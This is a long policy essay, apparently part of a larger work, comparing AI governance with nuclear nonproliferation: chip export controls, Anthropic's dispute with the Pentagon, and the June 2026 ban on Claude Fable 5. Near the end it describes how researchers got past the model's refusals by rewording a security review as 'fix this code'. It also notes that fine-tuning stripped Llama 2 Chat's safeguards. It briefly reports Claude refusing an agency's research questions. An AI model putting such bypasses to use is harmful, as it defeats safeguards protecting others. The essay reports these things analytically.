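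Chips look easier to control than nuclear equipment because some stages of chip production have only one manufacturer. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, made up of exporting countries, coordinates controls on dual-use goods that have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. However, chips are harder to detect at a border because they aren't radioactive.

The researchers compare training a model to enriching uranium, but acknowledge that a chip corresponds most closely to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. An inspector who knows how much uranium a state has enriched can estimate how many bombs it could have, because the uranium stays in the bomb. Training does not use up a chip, so the same chip can later train another model. Even under a treaty, a count of chips would show how fast a country could train and run models, but not how many models it had.

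*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Hendrycks wrote with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, compares the two inputs more directly. It claims that compute significantly determines AI capabilities, just as the quantity of fissile material influences a weapon's yield. But yield also depends heavily on design. The Nagasaki bomb, with about 6 kilograms of plutonium, was more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb, with about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. Design matters a great deal in AI too, because a better algorithm gets more capability from the same chips.

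The AI Frontiers essay rejects the comparison because AI has "no equivalent excludable input", meaning no input that a government can reliably keep from others. It describes nuclear nonproliferation as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get without them. The essay argues that chips don't meet this condition, because smugglers already move advanced Nvidia chips into China and Chinese manufacturers could eventually make equally good ones. Better algorithms can also partly replace chips, and the best chips may matter less if training ever larger models stops producing breakthroughs.

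Fissile material also doesn't fully fit the category of "finite, geographically concentrated raw materials" that the essay contrasts with copyable knowledge. Uranium ore is widespread, and the hard part is enriching it. A country with ore can try to build its own centrifuges. The cartel made this work slower, more expensive and easier to notice, but Pakistan and North Korea still obtained bombs. Chip controls could have similar effects for as long as the foreign suppliers keep their lead.

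The essay is more persuasive about how long that will last. It accepts only that export controls can give a country time before competitors catch up. Sastry and colleagues similarly suggest that compute policy may affect when others get an ability, but not whether they get it. Even the leading advocates of governing compute therefore offer little support for the expectation that chip controls will keep a dangerous ability permanently out of reach.

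### How better algorithms shrink the requirement

In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump has since revoked the order. Suppose a dangerous ability takes that much compute today, and better algorithms cut the requirement threefold each year. After three years, the requirement would be 27 times smaller (3 × 3 × 3), or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If it fell sixfold each year, it would be 216 times smaller, or about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

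The table converts the example's numbers into chips. It uses Sastry and colleagues' assumptions that an H100 runs at 30 per cent of its peak of 990 trillion operations a second and costs about $5.60 an hour to rent.

| | Compute needed (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 94 million | $520 million |
| After three years, falling threefold a year | 3.7 × 10^24 | 3.5 million | $19 million |
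| After three years, falling sixfold a year | 4.6 × 10^23 | 430,000 | $2.4 million |

Today's run would take 40,000 chips about 97 days and draw roughly 50 megawatts. In the sixfold case, 1,000 chips could finish in 18 days on little more than one megawatt, a load that is much easier to hide in an ordinary data centre. The table also leaves out hardware improvements. The computing power a dollar buys has doubled every two to two and a half years, so after three years the real costs would be lower still.

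The rate of improvement is very uncertain. Hernandez and Brown, whom Sastry and colleagues cite, found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image-recognition model had halved about every 16 months, a fall by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2022 that the requirement for image recognition halved every nine months (with a 95 per cent confidence interval from four to 25 months), or fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year. After three years, the ability in the example would need 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the slow end of that interval and 2 × 10^23 at the fast end, almost 200 times less. Neither study measured hacking or weapons design, so their results may not apply to the abilities that governments most want to restrict.

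Leading developers still depend on chips even as the compute needed for a given capability falls. They use the same algorithms and spend the savings on stronger models, so the compute used at the frontier has kept rising. Sastry and colleagues conclude that a few companies with huge data centres will probably still build the most capable models, as long as additional compute keeps improving them. A regulator that monitors the largest clusters could track the newest dangers while older ones spread to smaller developers. Sastry and colleagues suggest using the time before a danger spreads, and the more powerful models, to prepare defences.

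Compute thresholds can also miss specialised models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, took less than 10^23 operations to train, far below the general threshold in Biden's order. The order therefore set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A lower threshold covers more of the dangerous projects, but it also covers harmless research at smaller laboratories.

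The amount of uranium a weapon needs doesn't fall the way compute does in the example. If it did, the 25 kilograms in a significant quantity would shrink to less than one kilogram after three years, or to about 116 grams at the faster rate. A chain reaction needs enough material to keep neutrons from escaping. A small lump has a lot of surface for its volume, so too many neutrons leave before they can split another nucleus. The amount needed depends on properties of the nuclei that engineers can't change.

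A weapon designer can still reduce the amount of fissile material a bomb needs. A layer of metal around the core reflects neutrons back into it, and explosives can squeeze the core so that neutrons are more likely to hit a nucleus. Doubling the core's density cuts the mass needed for a chain reaction to about a quarter. But there is a limit to how much explosives can compress metal, so designers can't repeat this reduction every year. Experts can therefore disagree by a factor of eight about how much material a bomb needs without expecting that amount to fall by another factor of eight in the next few years.

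Improvements in enrichment more closely resemble those in AI. Centrifuges use a small fraction of the electricity that older gas-diffusion plants used, so a state can now make the same amount of bomb material in a smaller building that is harder to find.

### Why a copied model has no nuclear parallel

All these calculations concern training a model from scratch, which someone who has the weights can skip. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte portable drive, and copying the file leaves the original unchanged. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running a single copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips. Serving thousands of customers takes thousands of chips, so a chip shortage still limits how widely anyone can use a stolen model.

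A spy who steals a bomb design still needs fissile material to build the bomb, while a thief who steals a model's weights has the finished product and can keep copying it. Sastry and colleagues are interested in the comparison with uranium, but they find no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of weights.

Governments can also take nuclear material back. They can dilute highly enriched uranium with natural uranium until it is fit only for power stations. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the Nuclear Security Summits of the Obama years led to the removal of enough uranium and plutonium for about 150 bombs. No comparable operation could remove a model from every computer that has downloaded it. An order like the June 2026 export ban, which barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, can work only while the weights remain on the developer's servers.

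Meta invested heavily in the safety of Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model, but researchers removed most of its safeguards by fine-tuning it on a single processor for $200.

A developer can learn from a rival's model even without the file. In distillation, the developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby uses physics as an example. The first developer may have to pay physicists to write and solve problems, while a follower can collect worked solutions from the first developer's model. McGuire says distillation speeds up only parts of the work, and the follower still needs chips to train its model and serve its users. Even so, selling access to a model gives rivals some help in copying it, while storing nuclear weapons gives them no comparable help.

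Open releases, which AISI estimates are four to six months behind the frontier, are now the quickest way for frontier abilities to spread. Even at the sixfold annual rate, better algorithms would cut training costs by a factor of only about 2.4 in half a year, so few outsiders could afford to reproduce a frontier model that soon. But they don't need to if another well-funded developer publishes one nearly as good. A government that wants to slow the spread would therefore gain more from influencing the few developers that can afford such releases than from monitoring every small computing cluster.

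McGuire says the best open-weight models come from China, and he considers this a reason to limit the country's supply of chips. But each release needs only one developer with enough chips, and export controls cannot restrict the model once it is released. Mallaby would prefer the United States and China to agree not to release dangerous models. He doubts that a ban in one country would achieve much while developers in the other kept publishing them.

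### Chip controls on China

In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the United States began restricting exports to China of advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The rules did not cover ordinary chips. McGuire says officials expected compute to matter increasingly, so a shortage that Chinese developers could manage at first would hurt them more as training runs grew.

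Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the export limits. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. In December Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much stronger chip, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case instead of refusing them by default. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. A company could ship to China and Macau at most half as many chips as it sold to American customers for domestic use, outside laboratories had to test the chips in the United States, and chips passing through the country on their way to China faced a 25 per cent tariff.

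Amodei attacked the policy at the World Economic Forum in Davos that month, likening it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The comparison conveys how dangerous he thinks the sales are, but it misdescribes what Nvidia was selling. A warhead is a finished weapon with almost no civilian use, whereas chips are production equipment that a customer might use to train a hacking model, run a shopping website, or both. A closer nuclear comparison would be selling fast centrifuges to a country that already makes slower ones and has a large civilian industry. Many people would still oppose the sale, but they would have to ask how much it added to what the buyer could already produce.

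McGuire estimates that it could add a great deal. He said on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce only about 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even on generous assumptions. He said Huawei's best chip was about a fifth as good as Nvidia's and expected the gap to widen. McGuire helped design the controls, so he has reason to defend them, but he points out that Chinese AI companies themselves complain of having too little computing power.

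Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors. He had a point, because a company that can't buy foreign chips has to support domestic chipmakers. But that effect takes years to appear, whereas chips sold today can train models within months. Which effect matters more depends on how soon AI's most dangerous abilities arrive, and Huang and Amodei would probably disagree about that.

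China's own government held up much of the trade. The US had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but China restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, as Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026, while several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but calculates no faster. At the speed assumed in the table, a company with 10,000 H200s would need about 13 months for a run of 10^26 FLOP. The 600,000 in Hong Kong would need less than a week if someone could link them into one cluster.

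Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them and had left them out of its forecast. She did not explain why the shipments had stopped or say whether the halt was permanent.

Chinese developers have other ways to get compute. McGuire concedes smuggling remains a problem, and Mallaby says only about three American officials check for banned goods entering China. Developers can also rent chips abroad. McGuire said a Chinese company could, when the podcast was recorded, legally train its next model entirely on an American cloud service. The one advantage he saw was that the provider could cut the customer off if it knew who the customer was.

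A Chinese developer can use an AI chip that never enters China. On 16 November the Trump administration moved to limit chip sales to foreign data centres that plan to give Chinese companies remote access, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Nuclear exporters never faced this problem in the same form, because uranium can't be enriched through remote access to a data centre. When customs officers stop a shipment of centrifuges, the buyer doesn't get the use of those machines.

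It is hard to say how well the controls have worked. Mallaby puts Chinese models three to six months behind American ones and doubts that such a short lead matters much, since companies and armed forces may take longer than that to adopt a new model. McGuire replies that China would be even closer with more chips, and that it might lack the compute for a frontier training run by 2027 or 2028. Both could be right, and a small gap between the best models doesn't show that the controls failed, because a country can train an excellent model and still have too few chips to serve everyone who wants to use it.

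## Who builds the technology and who decides on its use

Chip controls restrict foreign buyers, but companies in the United States already own the most capable AI models and sell access to them around the world. The US government never faced this situation with nuclear weapons.

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project with public money. Companies took part only as contractors, and DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Congress then made state control law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission to own the country's fissile material and nearly every plant that could produce it. No company has ever owned an atomic bomb, so none has been able to refuse to sell one to the president. Under the Act, information about weapon design was secret from the moment someone produced it.

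AI developers started with private money and civilian customers. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thinks they had no choice. He argues in an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026) that companies can sustain the industry's capital spending of hundreds of billions of dollars a year only by selling to everyone, with the government as one customer among many. He sees a precedent in Bob Noyce, the chip pioneer who sold to the government but refused to design chips exclusively for it, because only the commercial market was big enough to pay for better ones. Anthropic later raised $81.3 billion from investors when it listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, more than any company had previously raised in a listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

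### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US military began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told his officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the new wording. Anthropic refused on the 26th, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes these dates from a later court opinion.

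Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* reprints Amodei's reasons. Agencies can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine those records into a picture of anyone's life. He did not object to autonomous weapons in principle, writing that they "may prove critical for our national defense", but he considered current models too unreliable to control them. He also complained that the Pentagon was making two contradictory threats. Labeling Anthropic a supply-chain risk would treat its product as a danger to the armed forces, while invoking the Defense Production Act of 1950 would treat it as essential to them.

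On 27 February Hegseth announced that Anthropic would be labelled a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. He said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have meant the company lost its cloud hosting, although the law seems to let him restrict only work connected with government contracts. The same day, OpenAI said it had agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified systems.

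Hegseth made the designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one, finding that he had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for speaking publicly about AI policy. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and held that a supplier can be a risk without intending harm. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared people might die if the model refused requests during combat. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read the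 law as requiring malicious intent.

The majority also thought that Anthropic could influence the model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had dropped its claim that the company could tamper with the military version after delivery, but the judges found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Anthropic's conduct in June makes that worry more credible. When it launched Fable 5, it said it would secretly make the model less effective at helping customers develop rival frontier models, which it estimated would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. After objections, it switched to openly passing such requests to an older model. In Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, Thompson takes the episode as evidence that the company could and would secretly alter its products to suit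 its own policies. He has a point, although the episode came three months after the designation and can't have been a reason for it.

Some of the judges' reasoning would apply to any developer. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Anthropic's model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description also fits OpenAI's models, which the Pentagon had just agreed to buy.

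On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later 17 former national security officials backed the request in a brief, arguing that Hegseth announced his decision first and looked for reasons afterwards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The administration opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the court to grant one because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

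Two days after the administration's filing, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk and that the department did not use Claude for "war activities". He complained that the company's terms of use prohibit battlefield management and weapons development, a broader set of restrictions than the two limits Anthropic has described. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which quotes him, also reports that American forces used the company's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

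### Thompson's argument

Thompson published his argument on 2 March, in the first days of the dispute. It can be set out in five premises and a conclusion:

1. Law constrains people only where somebody has the power to enforce it.
2. A few capabilities, nuclear weapons among them, are strong enough to limit what the United States can do. It can bomb Iran but not North Korea.
3. AI is becoming a capability of this kind, as Amodei himself maintains.
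4. A company that controls such a capability, and dictates how the armed forces may use it, is building a power base that could rival them.
5. No government will tolerate a rival of that kind if it can prevent one.

Conclusion: either Anthropic leaves the final decisions about military use to Congress and the president, or the government destroys the company or removes Amodei.

Thompson takes the third premise from Amodei's remark at Davos about chip sales and North Korea. Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* makes a different comparison, in a passage quoted in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*. He writes that a disturbed loner "probably can't build a nuclear weapon or release a plague", and worries that AI could remove the need for expertise in carrying out a biological attack. That fear is about what a customer might do with a model, and it doesn't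 imply that the model's owner could stand up to the American armed forces. The Davos remark comes closer to supporting the premise because it treats AI as strengthening a hostile state, but it was an offhand comparison in an interview about exports.

According to Ray Data Co's *Technological Scale and Government Control, Paramount/Netflix/Warner Bros* (2026), Thompson said in a follow-up that he had meant to analyse the conflict, not endorse the government's conduct. That is true of the threat to destroy Anthropic, which he says he doesn't want. But his original essay also contains plenty of opinion. He distrusts Amodei's judgement, would rather the US government held this power than Amodei, and wants new laws to deal with surveillance.

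Gruber (2026), a technology blogger, reads the essay as a case against rule by corporations and asks whether elected leaders or the heads of defence contractors should set military policy. He also notes that Congress was missing from the affair. This matters because Thompson's first option leaves the decision to Congress as well as the president, whereas Hegseth demanded that Anthropic defer to the executive in every case that existing law did not forbid. Thompson concedes that Congress is unlikely to pass a good surveillance law, but thinks it would be worse for a company head to decide alone.

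Wiblin, in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, accuses Thompson of sliding from predicting how powerful governments behave to saying what people should accept from them. He also doubts that fear of a private superpower explains what Hegseth did. A government with that fear would worry about every frontier developer, try to stop designs leaking to China and ask Congress for new powers. Instead, the Pentagon punished one company, Anthropic, and signed a contract with its closest competitor, OpenAI. Wiblin reports that the Pentagon accepted the same termination conditions from OpenAI that it had supposedly found intolerable from Anthropic.

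Events since Thompson's essay have not fit his two options well. Less than nine months later, Anthropic had lost its military contracts and was claiming billions of dollars in missed business, but Amodei still ran it and it had completed a record listing without accepting the Pentagon's terms. A judge had also ruled against Hegseth, which fits badly with the idea that power decides everything. Thompson can reply, as he said in March, that current models are too weak to trigger the real confrontation. In June, after the government had acted against two of Anthropic's models, he wrote that if they weren't powerful enough to justify it, the next ones would be. But this makes his prediction very hard to test, because he could count a crackdown as confirmation and explain the absence of one by saying that AI was not yet powerful enough.

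### The case for putting the state in charge

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had gone further than Thompson two years earlier. His 2024 memo *Situational Awareness* predicted a government project to build superintelligence by about 2027 or 2028 and argued that one was needed. He thought no start-up could protect its model weights from foreign spies, and that decisions about such a powerful technology needed a proper chain of command. "Imagine if we had developed atomic bombs by letting Uber just improvise", he wrote. The worry about spies is a good reason for the government to impose security standards or help companies meet them, but it is a reason for a government project only if companies can't meet them under public supervision.

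Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, bases his argument on the state's monopoly on force. An American may own a gun but not a tank with a working main gun or a nuclear bomb, because a state cannot enforce its laws if private citizens can defeat it. Smith says that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, would be the "Emperor of Earth" if the company alone controlled a superintelligence that obeyed it. He sees only two options, submitting to the state or overthrowing it.

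But governments maintain a monopoly on force without owning every arms factory, because the monopoly concerns who may use violence. In the United States, private companies build fighter jets and missiles, and the government licenses the exports and restricts who may buy these weapons. Smith's premise therefore supports strict control over the use and sale of dangerous AI, but it doesn't settle who should develop it.

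Smith also suggests that the law should treat AI agents used by the public like guns or tanks. He imagines a teenager who tricks an agent into ordering a lethal virus from a laboratory. He acknowledges the obvious objection that societies tolerate cars, despite the damage a driver can do, because banning them would wreck the economy. The teenager would be just as dangerous if the state owned the company that supplied his agent. Licensing, monitoring and checks at the laboratory would all do more to stop him than state ownership would.

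In *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, Erik Torenberg (2026), who works at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz but was not writing on its behalf, imagines the dispute taking place in 1945. A private company called McBombalds has built the first two atomic bombs, and President Truman wants to buy them to end the war. The company offers to demonstrate one over open water or to ship one with a switch that disarms it near cities, while it keeps an unrestricted arsenal of its own. Torenberg argues that if AI is what Amodei believes it is, the United States is already in this position, and that anyone who objects to the government's demand has to explain who else deserves such power.

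The best detail in Torenberg's story is that McBombalds, which sells atomic bombs, keeps a private arsenal. Anthropic's staff, whom voters never chose, can likewise run its models without the usual safeguards, whatever terms the company sets for its customers. But Torenberg builds his conclusion into the other details. McBombalds is the only supplier, its product has one use, and the country is fighting a world war. If six companies had been selling atomic bombs in 1945, Truman could have bought from one that accepted his terms, as the Pentagon did with OpenAI.

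### Patel's reply

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel answered both Thompson and Aschenbrenner on 11 March in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. He concedes that the Pentagon was entitled to stop buying from Anthropic, and says he might have done so himself, because armed forces can't depend on a supplier who may cut them off. As an example, he imagines Elon Musk reserving the right to end the armed forces' access to Starlink satellites if Musk decides that Congress hasn't authorised a war. But Patel objects that the government tried to ruin a company for declining to sell on its terms.

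Patel then rejects the comparison with a private bomb-maker. A nuclear bomb does one thing, whereas AI is more like industrialisation, which changed every part of the economy. Industrialisation also produced chemical weapons, aerial bombing and eventually the atomic bomb. Free societies responded by restricting those weapons, but did not let the state requisition any factory it wanted. Patel would similarly ban particular destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, and pass laws against governments abusing it.

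In *What Is Anthropic Thinking?*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, why private companies should build something that they compare to nuclear weapons. Clark compared AI to a factory that makes cars, scooters and nuclear weapons all at once. He said that society has to decide which products may leave the factory, and that Anthropic had worked with the government's nuclear security agency to test what its models knew about nuclear technology. Clark's analogy explains why the state need not own the whole factory, but not why the factory's owners should have a say in how the armed forces use the products that are allowed out, which was the issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

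Patel's proposal to regulate uses works best when the police can identify an offender and the victims can recover. It works badly against an engineered pathogen, since punishing the person who released it would come too late. Governments already license explosives and restrict access to the most dangerous pathogens before anyone misuses them. To prevent the worst harms from AI, rules would have to cover how developers test and secure their models as well as what customers do with them.

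Patel is wary of such rules because he worries about who will interpret them. A government could call a model manipulative for criticising its tariffs, or a threat to national security for refusing to help with surveillance. He admits he doesn't know how to design a regulator that a would-be despot couldn't exploit. Narrower legal definitions and independent courts would reduce the danger, though the split between the two courts in Anthropic's case shows that judges can disagree about how much a vague security law allows.

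The same fear leads Patel to deny that the state would be a safer steward, and he supports this view with a calculation. The United States has about 100 million surveillance cameras. Having an AI model examine one frame from each camera every ten seconds would cost about $30 billion a year, at 1,000 tokens a frame (tokens are the small units into which models divide their input) and ten cents per million tokens. Patel assumes that the price of a given level of ability falls tenfold each year, so the annual cost would be $300 million after two years. These figures leave out the cost of getting access to the cameras and acting on what the model finds. But they show that the price of analysis, which has protected people's privacy until now, may soon stop doing so.

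Handing AI to the state would therefore remove the danger of an unelected company with enormous power, but increase the danger of a government that no longer needs many willing officials to watch its citizens. Patel doesn't think private ownership prevents such surveillance either. If the frontier companies refused to help, he expects that some other supplier would have a good enough model and no objections within a year or so, so he wants laws limiting the government itself. The economist Tyler Cowen also opposes nationalisation.

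### Rules, ownership and compulsion

People who argue about "government control" of AI often mean different policies. One is public regulation, which applies to everyone who makes or uses a product, as aviation rules do. To justify it, a government needs to show only that the product can seriously harm other people, and the hacking tests of 2026 are enough to show that for frontier AI. Wiblin has supported such oversight for years and sees no hypocrisy in opposing what Hegseth did. He compares himself to a voter who wants the fire chief to have the power to close streets but objects when the chief uses that power to collect bribes.

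Anthropic has asked for regulation as well. Its safety roadmap, which Patel quotes, suggests that governance of the most advanced models may need to be "closer to nuclear energy or financial regulation" than to current rules for software. The nuclear comparison here is with power stations, which in the United States are mostly privately owned and operate under federal licences.

State ownership needs a stronger justification than a technology's power. Even in the nuclear case, ownership depended on what people used the technology for, not on its power alone. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the government owned both civilian and military nuclear technology. Congress let companies own reactors under licence in 1954 and nuclear fuel in 1964. Fission was as powerful as before, but it now had a civilian market. Weapons stayed with the government because they had no legitimate private use.

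Thompson's premises about power justify state ownership of AI only if its main use is military, which is false for a general-purpose technology. A government that nationalised a frontier developer would also take over tools used by hospitals, banks and software companies, and would have to replace any revenue and investment the company lost. It could avoid much of this by building its own military models and leaving commercial models to private companies. This would be closer to what Congress did in 1954, although military and commercial uses would be harder to separate because a commercial model can have unintended military abilities.

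AI's wide use also weakens Thompson's prediction. A government that tries to crush a supplier of general-purpose technology hurts that supplier's customers and investors, which gives them a reason to resist. Microsoft and OpenAI supported Anthropic's case against the designation. Patel suggests that a technology company forced to choose between its AI supplier and a small Pentagon contract might well give up the contract.

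Patel's history of industrialisation leaves out the times when democracies have commandeered industry, forcing particular owners to supply the state on its terms. In 1942 the US government stopped civilian car production so that the factories could make arms. Ten years later, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. Commandeering is easiest to defend when there is an emergency, a law that permits it and no other supplier. The Pentagon could hardly claim to have no other supplier on the day it reached a deal with OpenAI.

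Hegseth threatened to commandeer Claude under the Defense Production Act but did not do so. The designation that the appeals court upheld is milder. It keeps Anthropic's products out of the Pentagon's systems and its contractors' military work, so it resembles a customer's refusal to buy, extended to that customer's suppliers. The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief for the government, argues that a vendor able to withhold critical technology is an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage. That is a good reason for an army to choose another vendor, but it does not support Hegseth's original demand that contractors stop all business with Anthropic, including non-military work.

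Patel accepts one exception to his argument. He agrees that a company should not remain in private hands if it alone could build robot armies and superhuman hackers and had a lead that nobody could close. The number of civilian uses would hardly matter then, because the owner could overpower everyone else. Patel instead expects many developers to compete, and says this is his main disagreement with people who want the state to take over. The evidence so far favours him, since several companies have models close to the frontier and open releases follow within months. If one developer did pull far ahead, transferring control to the White House would still leave the same power in very few hands, so the case for public control would also be a case for giving Congress and the courts a real share in it.

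## The June 2026 export ban and the arguments of Tyler Cowen and others

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic not to let foreigners use its two strongest models. The order, which lasted eighteen days, left the company in private hands. It resembled existing American law that limits which foreigners may learn sensitive nuclear technology.

### From release to recall

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers. These are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look dangerous. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

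Researchers at Amazon then found a way round some of Fable's safeguards, and the White House heard about it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), officials asked Anthropic to pause the release and it refused. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reports in *AI #173* that officials telephoned Dario Amodei and later complained that he hadn't taken the problem seriously. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, requiring it to get a licence before providing either model to anyone abroad or to any foreigner in the United States, including its own foreign employees.

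The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it shut off both models for everyone that night. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. But the shutdown also cut off the National Security Agency's access to Mythos, as Mowshowitz notes in *The Once And Future Fable #4*.

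On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. On 30 June he removed the export controls on both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes his letter as stating that a licence is "no longer required" for either model. Business Standard's *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism* describes Mythos 5 as still restricted, which is right about access but not about the export licence. Anthropic still offered Mythos only to approved partners and was consulting the government about adding others at home and abroad.

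In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with officials on security protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to the AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. The Commerce Department kept the right to bring back licensing if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Ten days before the ban, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of new models and explicitly avoided licences. After what happened to Anthropic, other developers had reason to question how voluntary the testing was.

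### The legal tools

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the US Commerce Department tell a single company that a particular product needs an export licence. Commerce doesn't have to consult the public first, and the requirement takes effect when the letter arrives. The department had used the same method against Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025. These letters suit an emergency because they are quick and can target one product, but they also let officials act without publishing their evidence or a standard that other developers could follow.

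The order reached people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule. If a company shows controlled technology to a Brazilian engineer in its California office, the law treats this as an export to Brazil, because the engineer could take the knowledge home. Rules on civil nuclear technology are similar, and a reactor company may need the Energy Department's permission before sharing sensitive know-how with a foreign employee. The Commerce Department's rule normally exempts permanent residents, but Anthropic described the June order as covering any foreign national.

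The deemed export rule fits a chatbot poorly. A foreigner who used Fable received answers, not the model's weights, and the department had long advised cloud companies that letting a customer run software remotely does not by itself export the software. Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thought Anthropic could plausibly have won in court but was in no position to sue.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that before this order the United States had never applied export controls to an AI model, only to chips. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, more carefully calls the order the first known use of the kind. Both claims hold only for controls that the government enforced. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, his administration issued a rule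 that required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 FLOP or more. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it.

Biden's rule would have controlled the transfer of a model's weights, while the June order restricted the use of a model whose weights never left Anthropic. Biden's officials largely exempted companies based in 18 allied countries, but Lutnick exempted no allies, so a British bank lost access on the same terms as a Chinese intelligence agency.

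### What the Amazon researchers found

Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report and described the experiment in a statement that Mowshowitz reprints. The researchers took open-source programs with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused when they asked it to review the code for security issues, but it complied when they asked it to "fix this code". The researchers then turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs, which took several manual steps. Moussouris thought this should never have led to an export control.

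Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic lists could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Moussouris's account is consistent with it. Their evidence covers only one technique, and Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once.

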